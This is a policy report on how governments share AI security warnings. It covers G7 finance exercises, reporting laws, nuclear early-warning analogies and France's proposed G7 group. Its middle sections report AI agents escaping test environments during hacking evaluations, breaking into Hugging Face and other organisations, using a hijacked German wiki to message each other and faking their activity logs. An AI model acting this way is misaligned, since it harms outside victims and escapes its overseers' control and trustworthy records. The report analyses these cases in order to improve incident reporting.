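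The authorities have published very little about what went wrong in any of these exercises. The Bank of Canada (2026) said the 2026 sessions tested "key improvements" identified through earlier simulations and workshops, but it did not name any. The public lessons are therefore mostly general advice on how to run an exercise.

### The 2026 exercises on frontier AI

G7 finance ministers became much more concerned about frontier models in 2026, especially Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding flaws in software. In May they agreed to exchange information and prepare concrete steps against attacks that use the most advanced models, as The Nation Thailand reported. At Évian in June, the G7 leaders asked for more work on AI and finance. By July the G7 was preparing to examine common standards for AI security in finance, according to The Nation Thailand's *G7 to discuss AI cyber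 defence standards for financial institutions*. In that article, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, argued that banks could not fix every flaw at once and had to decide which to repair first.

On 15 October the ministers and central bank governors approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI, in which officials talk through their response to an invented crisis. A Japanese official gave the main details in The Straits Times' *G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks*:

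- The G7's financial authorities will design the simulations.
- The exercises will test whether existing protocols work against AI-driven attacks.
- Private financial institutions may join, depending on the simulation.
- The authorities will use the results to revise their crisis manuals.

The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Financial Times, adds two possible scenarios: criminals use AI to strengthen a cyber attack, or attackers target the infrastructure AI depends on. Neither report gives a date for the first exercise or mentions AI developers as participants.

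### How such an exercise might run

*G-7 Fundamental Elements of Cyber Exercise Programmes* (2020) describes how to plan an exercise. Planners first choose a few measurable objectives, such as finding out whether every authority knows who can activate the joint response. They then write a plausible scenario and invite people who would have to deal with it, including lawyers and press officers as well as technical experts. If planners notice a gap in the crisis manual while preparing, the guide suggests they leave it alone or tell the manual's owner, because quietly fixing it would hide the problem from everyone else.

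On the day, a facilitator presents the scenario and asks questions. Nobody touches a real bank's computers. The planners also prepare extra events, called injects, which they can use to steer the discussion back if it goes in an unhelpful direction. An invented exercise about an AI agent might go like this:

| Time in the scenario | What the participants learn | What the facilitator asks |
|---|---|---|
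| 08:00 | An intruder is changing payment records at an Italian bank through software that banks in four other G7 countries also use | Does Italy warn the others now or wait until it is sure? |
| 10:00 | Banks in Germany and Canada find the same intruder, which changes its methods whenever staff block it | Who can activate the joint response? |
| 12:00 | Logs suggest that the intruder is an AI agent running on an American developer's model | Who calls the developer, and what may they disclose about the banks? |
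| 15:00 | The developer could shut the model down, but 40 other banks use it to detect fraud | Who decides whether the shutdown is worth it? |
| 17:00 | Customers are withdrawing money because of a rumour online | Will the seven governments give the public the same message? |

The noon question may well be the most revealing. Officials who have worked together for years would probably know how to reach the Bank of Italy, but they might not have a phone number for an AI developer's security team, or know whether confidentiality rules let them share a bank's logs with that team.

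Immediately afterwards, the participants discuss what they noticed. The assessors then consider whether people judged the problem correctly, followed existing policy, took effective action and knew what the others were doing. A final report assigns each correction to someone and sets a deadline. For example, the US Treasury might have until March to add the leading developers to its emergency contact list. The next exercise can test whether the corrections worked.

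LB.ua's source is a little generous in comparing the exercises to a pilot practising emergencies in a flight simulator, because officials at a tabletop exercise only have to explain what they would do, not do it. They can discover that two ministries both think they are in charge, but not whether anyone would answer the telephone at night. The 2020 guide recommends other kinds of exercise for that, including one in which staff check telephone numbers, stand-ins and alarm systems.

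According to International Monetary Fund figures cited by LB.ua, attackers exploited flaws on or before the day of their publication in more than 70% of cases in 2026, compared with about 20% in 2018. A protocol that requires a morning of consultation could therefore be too slow to help, even if everybody follows it. The financial authorities should follow the tabletop exercises with timed ones. Japan's financial regulator is already considering using advanced AI models in its drills for banks, which could show staff how quickly a real model operates.

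### Why finance has moved further

The most important reason is probably that financial authorities already supervise the firms they want to protect. Banks generally have to tell a supervisor about serious cyber incidents, so the authorities have information to exchange and staff to handle it. When an exercise exposes a weakness, a supervisor can press its banks to correct it. The G7 countries have no comparable network of supervisors for AI developers.

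Financial authorities also have an interest in warning each other. Banks in different countries lend to one another and use the same payment systems and software, so an attack in Italy might affect Canada within a day. If Italy warns Canada this year, it can expect Canada to warn it in the future. The ministers can rehearse their response to an attack without agreeing on how to regulate AI, since a frozen payment system has to be restarted regardless of who or what caused the failure.

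The Cyber Expert Group also benefited from experience. It had been meeting for about a decade before it turned to frontier AI, and its members had run several joint exercises, so they could add AI to an existing programme instead of arguing about whether to create one.

Still, finance's lead is limited. The 2025 statement sets no requirements, and as of October 2026 the frontier AI exercises had been approved but not yet held. The G7's finance work has advanced further in preparing for attacks on banks than in preventing AI systems from causing them.

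### Whether the methods would transfer to AI developers

Much of the method would transfer easily. A handful of companies develop the most capable models, so a government could put all their security teams on one contact list. Developers and governments could agree what counts as an emergency, which channel to use and who may see the information. They could also rehearse an agent's escape the way banks rehearse an attack. None of this would require a new law.

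The supervision would be harder to transfer. A bank's supervisor can ask difficult questions if the bank doesn't take part, but in many places a developer could decline. Financial law partly addresses this. The EU can designate technology suppliers as critical to financial firms, and the UK Treasury has a similar power. Financial authorities then oversee those suppliers. A frontier developer that became essential to banks might qualify, but this oversight would exist to protect finance, so it would be an odd basis for handling an AI agent's break-in at a hospital.

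The exchange would also be less equal. Every G7 country has important banks, but in the interview Katayama named three American companies, Anthropic, Alphabet and OpenAI, as the leaders in AI. The US government would often hear about a problem first, and the other governments would have less to offer in return. They could still contribute their own test results and reports from victims in their countries.

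Wei and Heim's advice to separate learning from enforcement also applies to urgent warnings. The Cyber Expert Group similarly suggests distinguishing a public body's role as a supervisor from its role as a co-ordinator. Any such split would need clear limits so that a company cannot hide a serious failure by reporting it only to the office that does not enforce the rules.

The easiest first step would be to invite developers to the new finance exercises. The group's guides already recommend including important suppliers. If only banks and financial authorities attend, they will have to guess how quickly a developer could identify an account or shut down an agent, and these may be the most important facts in the scenario.

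### The missing evidence of actual exchange

These groups meet, publish guidance and, in finance, hold exercises. There is almost no public information about whether they exchange warnings during real attacks. Members of the Cyber Expert Group may have exchanged such warnings through the group many times, but its published guidance and exercise announcements describe no instance. The finance ministers agreed in May 2026 to exchange information about AI-enabled attacks without disclosing what they would share or how quickly. The Cybersecurity Working Group lists sharing threat analyses among its purposes but gives no example of one it has shared.

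Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers would benefit from knowing which authority is slow to respond. But the groups could publish three figures each year without helping attackers: how often members used the emergency channel, how long it took to reach all of them, and how many corrections from earlier exercises were overdue.

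## How governments learned of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

In 2026, AI agents from four American developers got into other organisations' computers without permission, mostly during tests of the agents' hacking ability. Governments heard about these cases from developers, victims, journalists and outside researchers, sometimes months later. The cases are a good test of international information sharing because some of the victims were not American.

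### The July attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

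| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission during training, and an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on duty advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal system and shuts that system down; hacking tests resume two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
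| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attacker has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

KQED reported that Hugging Face had stopped the attack by itself days before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had also gone to law enforcement without knowing who was behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

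OpenAI told Hugging Face about the attack on the day it found the connection, nine days after the attack began, or roughly ten by the count in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The delay in July therefore came from failing to notice what its agents were doing rather than from keeping quiet about it. OpenAI's conduct before July is open to stronger criticism. Metz and Stone point out in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team had spotted the unauthorised internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

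On 6 July, a day after finding the damage to its internal system, OpenAI told the company that makes the software about the flaw the agents had used. Software firms have well-established practices for reporting flaws to one another, but none for reporting that agents keep escaping from tests. Hugging Face apparently received no warning before the attack, although in May OpenAI's agents had already used leaked login details belonging to some of Hugging Face's customers.

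OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach, according to a person quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. The White House was monitoring the case by 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). OpenAI also notified the EU authorities, but the date is not public.

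### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the Australian government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. OpenAI reported the break-in to the government on 10 September, 84 days later.

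Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). The complaint is fair from Australia's point of view, because for 84 days its officials could not check whether the agent had left anything behind or whether other government websites had the same weakness.

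The right remedy depends on when OpenAI discovered the access, which is unclear. If it knew in June, a legal deadline for reporting would have helped. If it found out only in September, while reviewing old records, a deadline that starts on discovery would have made no difference, and OpenAI would have needed better monitoring of its agents instead. Governments that want faster warnings therefore have to set rules for both detection and reporting.

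### Cases that emerged months later

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The earliest case dated to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Meta disclosed a similar case about a week after Anthropic. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

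Irregular, a start-up that tests models' security for developers, ran both the Meta and Google tests. A spokesperson for the company told reporters that Meta's case involved the test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A shared warning is useful in such cases because when a supplier makes a mistake for one developer, its other customers need to check their own tests that day. It is unclear whether Irregular or Anthropic privately warned those customers before the public announcement.

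In another case involving OpenAI, its agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring and left each other messages there. They wrote about 18,000 posts in two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI officials knew about the episode and chose not to disclose it. The company confirmed it on 5 September, after Reuters had reported it, and later said it had not considered it a security incident. OpenAI has since filed a report with the European Commission, which refuses to say when it received the report.

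Even the US government has had to rely partly on outsiders to learn of such incidents. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways, but said it had found no sign of a break-in. On the same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

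| Case | Date of event | When the developer knew | When the affected party knew | How a government found out | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July, with earlier signs from May | By 16 July, but not who was responsible until 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI contacted the US government by 23 July | 9 days until OpenAI told the victim |
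| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September | 84 days |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring | Weeks before 5 September | Unclear | OpenAI reported to the European Commission on an undisclosed date | At least 3 months until OpenAI confirmed it |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; Anthropic told the public on 30 July | At least 3 months for the earliest case |
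| Three companies (Google) | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; Google told the public after a newspaper's inquiry | At least 2 months |

The victim with the shortest wait had its own security team and announced the attack itself. Smaller organisations may not notice an intruder, so they depend much more on the developer.

### What the law required

The EU and California had reporting rules when these events took place, and New York's will take effect in January 2027.

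| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Frontier developers |
| What they must report | Serious incidents | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
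| Who receives the report | The European AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New York State |
| Can the recipient send it abroad? | Yes, under a confidentiality agreement | Foreign governments are not among the listed recipients | Unclear |

The EU duty to report serious incidents comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission has published a reporting template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

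California's penalties are much smaller. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, usually every three months. An incident report can be very short. It must give the date, the nature of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

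New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, described in Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*, will apply only to the same narrow set of incidents as California's. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that Illinois has also copied California's definition of an incident.

### Why California and the EU treated the same attack differently

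Under the definition that the three states share, a developer has to report when:

1. somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm, on a scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

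At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". His office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable. Neither statement discussed the definition in detail.

Arnold and Llerena did so in July. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind could apply. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, though the agents may only have used every means available to finish their task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. The hardest requirement to meet was the greater risk of catastrophe, because the attack on Hugging Face fell far short of mass injury.

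California's conclusion was reasonable given what officials knew on 10 August, but later evidence weakens it. Outside investigators reported at the end of the month that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deception. OpenAI itself described the hacking abilities the agents showed as "a critical shift in the security landscape". A lawyer could now reasonably argue that the attack met the fourth definition. The larger problem, as Arnold and Llerena also argue, is that the state would have needed a detailed report from the company to decide whether the company had to report at all.

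Under the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, a serious cybersecurity breach can be reportable even if no one is killed or injured. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future attacks may not be.

Article 55 applies to models that a company has placed on the market. The model chiefly responsible for the attack was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part, and some of its agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Its involvement probably brought the attack within the EU rules. If the next break-in involves only an unreleased model, its developer could argue that the rules don't apply. This gap is serious because developers usually test their most capable models before release, often with safeguards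 switched off.

California has since used other powers to get information. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported on 2 October that the state's attorney general had opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. In November, he sued the company, accusing it of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. A subpoena can obtain far more information than an SB 53 report, but it comes much too late to help in an emergency.

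### Whether a report can cross a border

A California official who receives an incident report may share it with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The official must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. The law does not list foreign governments as recipients, so a report about an attack on a Japanese hospital would presumably have to reach Japan through Washington. The public cannot request the reports. According to CalMatters (2025), the Office of Emergency Services will publish a summary each year from 2027, but that is too infrequent to serve as a warning.

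The EU has a better legal route. Under Article 78(5) of the AI Act, the Commission and member states can share confidential information with the authorities of countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement with them. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this route, because European officials may soon receive reports that bear on American security. Britain, Canada and Japan could use it too. However, the article only permits sharing, so someone in Brussels still has to decide to do it.

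The OECD's common criteria for describing incidents could make such exchanges easier. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, is meant to align with the OECD's framework. But according to Freshfields, another law firm, the guidance does not cover the separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models. A report about a faulty recruitment tool may therefore be easier to compare across countries than one about an agent that breaks into a company.

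There is no public evidence that a G7 or OECD channel carried a warning about any of these cases, though American officials could easily have called their G7 counterparts in July without announcing it. The OECD's news monitor could only have picked up the cases after the press reported them.

A G7 channel would have missed one of the victims, Australia, which belongs to the OECD and the Five Eyes but not to the G7. Any G7 arrangement for urgent warnings would need a way to reach countries outside the group, because an agent looking for data can target systems in any country.

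### GovAI's critique of the reporting rules

The public learned of the recent cases from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government testers, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation GovAI in September 2026. Several places already required incident reporting, so Kara concludes that the rules have important gaps. Governments may also have received secret reports, but California officials confirmed that their state's law had not covered the best-known case.

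Kara makes seven recommendations:

1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases;
4. make it easier to establish which agent was responsible;
5. specify which records developers must keep;
6. try out "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
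7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second would improve governments' knowledge the most, because almost all of the cases above happened during training or testing. The fourth would help victims most directly. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but for days it could not work out whose agent it was. If the agent had carried a reliable identifier, the company could have contacted OpenAI immediately.

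The case for independent investigations is also strong. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what its agents had done, and they produced valuable findings. But they could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs that OpenAI's staff had noticed in May, and they had agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. A government needs to know about both to judge whether OpenAI acted responsibly.

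It is more difficult to decide how developers should report near misses. METR had already found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. If developers had to report every attempt, officials would receive thousands of reports and could overlook an important one. A more practical rule would require developers to report promptly whenever an agent gets into somebody else's computer without permission, even if it causes no harm, and to summarise lesser cases every few months. Arnold and Llerena similarly favour regular reports on unreleased models, and would let companies send a simple notice first if a full report would interfere with stopping the damage.

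Companies will like the safe harbour recommendation best. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and now faces a lawsuit over it, so other developers' lawyers may well advise them to say less. But a government should not promise to ignore dangerous carelessness just because a company admitted it. One compromise would be to bar prosecutors from using the report as evidence but let them investigate the event by other means.

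Kara's seven recommendations would give each government more to share, but none is about governments sharing reports with each other. Governments would need a separate agreement to settle who shares what.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, OpenAI published its own rules on misalignment, meaning cases in which a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. Employees can flag a possible case to the safety and alignment teams, who decide whether to investigate and whether to tell the public. The company says it may publish before it fully understands what happened, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

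OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In October 2025, according to one of them, a model that could not find a source uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it. In April 2026, a group of agents that were supposed to use only local files put some of those files on the public internet to share them. OpenAI warned that the six reports were not a complete list and did not show how often such incidents happen.

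These disclosures are useful, and they include the kind of near miss that the state laws leave out. Publishing early is also sensible because other developers can start checking their own models while the investigation continues. But under the framework OpenAI judges its own cases, and earlier in the year it decided that the German wiki was not worth mentioning. OpenAI says it will develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, which would help.

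The framework also does little for victims and foreign governments. Public reports are a poor way to warn one organisation that an agent has its passwords. The Hugging Face attack would have fallen into a separate category for complex investigations involving third parties, so the cases that most need a quick warning may take the longest to report. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. If this becomes the main official channel, Australia would depend on Washington to pass on warnings.

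In August, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A company that already discloses its failures has an interest in making its competitors do the same.

### What nuclear accident warnings have that AI warnings lack

A similar problem arose with nuclear power. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet authorities did not warn other countries. Workers at a Swedish power station discovered the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had agreed the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) administers.

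The Convention is short, and most of it concerns four practical questions. The right-hand column shows how governments might answer them for AI agents.

| | Nuclear convention | A possible version for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a warning? | A release of radioactive material that has crossed a border, or may do so, and could affect safety in another country | An agent gets into a computer system in another country without permission, or probably has |
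| How fast? | Immediately, with further details as they become available | On the day the developer has good reason to believe it, with a full report later |
| Who receives it? | The countries that may be affected and the IAEA, through contact points that are available at all times | One office in each country, with somebody on duty at night |
| Who may see it? | Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender provides it in confidence | The victim gets what it needs to protect itself; details of the model stay confidential |

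The trigger is probably the most valuable part to copy. A likely release is enough for a government to warn its neighbours, even if nobody has fallen ill. California's law mostly requires injury or catastrophe first. The suggested trigger would have covered both the Medicare portal and the German wiki, without any argument about whether a model had meant to deceive its developer.

Confidentiality should be less of an obstacle to an urgent warning than to a full investigation. Australia needed to know which website the agent had entered, when, and whether it still had access. None of this would have revealed how OpenAI trains its models. The company could have sent those facts first and negotiated over sensitive information afterwards.

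The nuclear field also separates emergency reporting from reporting meant for learning. Besides the Convention, the IAEA runs separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors, which Wei and Heim cite as a possible model for AI. Plant operators can use these systems to learn from faults that never threatened anyone abroad. A similar, slower system for AI could handle near misses, leaving the emergency channel free for urgent reports.

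Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people. One study they cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States are reported to the aviation regulator. Most of these reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. For AI agents, victims and outside researchers should be able to report as well as developers, as the cases of Hugging Face and Transluce show.

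Radiation from a reactor accident sets off detectors in neighbouring countries, so a government that hides the accident can expect to be caught. An AI agent may leave few traces, and a victim that finds them may still not know where the agent came from. Warnings about agents therefore depend more on the developer's honesty and the quality of its records.

The other difference is that the governments bound by the Convention license nuclear plants and can order operators to tell them about an accident, while many governments have no such power over AI developers. If the United States had promised to warn Australia about agents immediately, it could have kept that promise only if OpenAI had told American officials first. An international agreement on warnings would need a national law in every country where frontier developers are based, requiring them to report incidents involving unreleased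 models as well as those on sale.

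## The proposed G7 group on frontier AI and the American refusal

In autumn 2026, France asked the other G7 governments to set up a high-level group that would test frontier models and share information about risks and incidents. The United States would not commit, so France could only publish the idea as an option in a chair's statement. Governments could have used the group to warn each other about AI agents, and there is no public evidence that they used any G7 channel to do this during the year's break-ins.

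### From the Évian summit to the September talks

Several people at the Évian summit in June had already asked for a new arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the leaders that countries needed an "international forum" to set globally accepted testing standards, analyse risks impartially and help governments co-operate, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, said afterwards that "the consensus was we need something". President Macron wanted the relevant agencies to co-operate first, so that democratic governments could work together smoothly on security.

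Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked for a coalition led by the United States. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports, citing anonymous sources, that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the Americans could lead it.

The US government was somewhat reluctant even before the summit. In May, French officials told reporters that the United States was unwilling to discuss regulating "industry players" in the G7 (Herrero, 2026, *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech, regulating Big Tech*). In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models. Macron welcomed the American recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist".

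Canada was the first to publicly describe a new body. On 22 September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his G7 counterparts that day about an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release. He had also discussed AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

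Carney had compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis. That board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and reviews how its members apply agreed standards, but cannot force them to comply. The comparison is imperfect because Solomon's board would examine individual models, while the Financial Stability Board does not inspect individual banks.

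France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, later told the French Senate that she had held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, to seek commitments to a high-level group. Solomon's conversation was probably part of the September meeting. That meeting seems to have been informal, since Jiji Press's *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* (2026) described the October meeting as the ministers' first gathering since May.

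### The chair's statement of 20 October

The digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of young people online. The OECD took part in both discussions. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only the one about young people.

The French presidency's statement on AI security divided the risks of frontier models into two groups, according to 春夏冬, who worked from Japan's provisional translation. The first is cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The second is the malicious use of the models for hacking or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

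The mention of loss of control is new. In May the ministers wrote about flaws, attacks and misuse, but not clearly about harmful actions that an AI system takes without authorisation. The attack on Hugging Face came between the two meetings and may explain the change, which the United States did not necessarily accept.

The ministers also discussed measures that developers could take at every stage of a model's life, explicitly including the period before release. This improves on the incident provisions of the 2023 code of conduct, which apply only from deployment onward, but the measures are still only things that developers "could" do.

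The presidency wrote that G7 members need a co-ordinated and convergent approach to understanding and identifying risks and incidents and to sharing information about them. This goes further than the leaders did at Évian, where they asked only the financial cyber group to improve its information sharing, "as appropriate". But the presidency did not propose a format or deadline for sharing information, or say who should receive it. "Convergent" is also vague enough that the EU and California could claim to converge by adopting similar definitions of an incident while keeping their own reporting deadlines.

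The presidency wanted to build on existing work, with developers and independent experts taking part voluntarily. It listed:

- the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government testers;
- international and European standards bodies, especially ISO/IEC, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC;
- the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance;
- the Hiroshima reporting framework.

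These bodies can help governments measure risks and describe them in the same way, but none is set up to send urgent warnings, for example to a hospital on a Sunday. The high-level group could have helped with this, because the presidency proposed it partly for serious, fast-moving developments that affect several areas at once. It would have connected the digital officials with the three existing cyber groups.

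Jiji Press reported that the ministers had "agreed" to strengthen co-operation and consider common methods of assessing risk, and had discussed how to ensure rapid reporting and responses when somebody uses advanced AI in a cyber attack. The ministers may well have agreed on this much orally, but France did not obtain a joint text.

Japan was publicly supportive, and its minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered to co-operate with the OECD and the other G7 countries on risk assessment and information sharing. 春夏冬 points out that Japan benefits when the G7 builds on existing work, because it can bring in the Hiroshima framework unchanged. Governments would first have to compete over the design and leadership of a completely new institution. Even governments that liked the French idea therefore had reasons to keep the group small.

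At the same meeting, France proposed an international platform for scientific co-operation on the risks young people face online, and the participants will discuss how to launch it. So the objection to the AI group was probably not just that it was new.

### How the group might have worked

Le Hénanff described a group that would test advanced models and exchange information about risks and incidents. In the chair's statement, the group's main purpose is to link the G7's separate tracks. One group could do all of this, but each task would need different people.

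Senior officials would have to rely on specialists to run the tests, such as those at France's institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, and its American and British counterparts. The group would decide who tests what and who sees the results. If a company were about to release a new model, for example, British testers could measure how well it hacks, French testers could check whether its agents stay inside a test environment, and Japanese testers could repeat the most worrying result, so that each government would learn more than it could on its own.

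Exchanging incident information would be more routine. A cyber agency that received a report about an agent would remove the victim's confidential details and send the rest to its counterparts. If the agent had entered the systems of a bank in one country and a power company in another, the high-level group could bring the financial authorities, cyber agencies and diplomats onto the same call.

France left the most difficult details open, at least in public. The last column of the table gives one possible answer to each question.

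| Question | What France has made public | Why it matters | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would belong? | A "high-level" group within the G7 | Ministers can make decisions but cannot read an activity log. Countries outside the G7 also have victims | One senior official and one technical deputy from each member, who can invite any affected country |
| What would trigger a meeting? | Serious, fast-moving developments across several areas | One government might call a meeting after a near miss while another waited for deaths | An agent has probably entered systems in two or more countries without permission |
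| Who could see the information? | Nothing specific | A test result can reveal which model is best at attacking a power grid | The government that supplies the information decides who else may see it |
| How would the group reach companies? | Voluntary co-operation | A developer could refuse to answer in the first few hours | A round-the-clock contact at each developer, agreed in advance and backed by national law |

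Secrecy would probably be the hardest issue to settle. The EU takes part in the G7, so members would need to decide whether the European Commission could pass information on to all 27 EU countries. A government might also want to keep quiet about a flaw that its intelligence service hoped to use. If members feared that others would do this, they would share less.

Access to companies would matter more in practice. Even with excellent rules, a group that could not reach a developer at night would learn about an agent only around the time the press reported on it.

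### The American refusal

Le Hénanff told the senators that her meetings had not produced the commitments she wanted, because Washington preferred its own approach. The United States was not ready to join a statement with the other six members and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*, a summary of a Politico Europe report.

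By 5 November the story had reached Greece, where Κουνέλη (2026), in *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, described the American response as a block and a rejection. Le Hénanff's account is slightly softer, because she said the Americans asked for time, which does not rule out joining later. The public evidence for the refusal consists of her testimony and comments by an anonymous White House official. The two disagree about whether the group was a good idea, but they agree that the United States did not support it.

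France argues that no government can see all the risks of frontier models on its own, because a company may develop a model in one country, run it in a second and cause harm in a third. In the chair's statement, the French presidency stressed that the G7 could play a unique role in co-ordinating like-minded countries. France could also point out that officials working on AI security are split across four separate G7 channels, and that nobody is responsible for bringing them together in an emergency.

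The White House official called the proposal a vaguely defined framework and said the administration was worried about creating unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which was said to bring government and industry together to speed up innovation and the safe deployment of models.

The complaint about vagueness is fair. From what France has published, it is difficult to tell whether it mainly wanted a group to test models or one to link committees. Testing models requires laboratories, security clearances and access to unreleased systems, while linking committees requires little more than a contact list. But governments normally negotiate such details, and the United States could have offered to join a narrower group, such as one that met only in emergencies.

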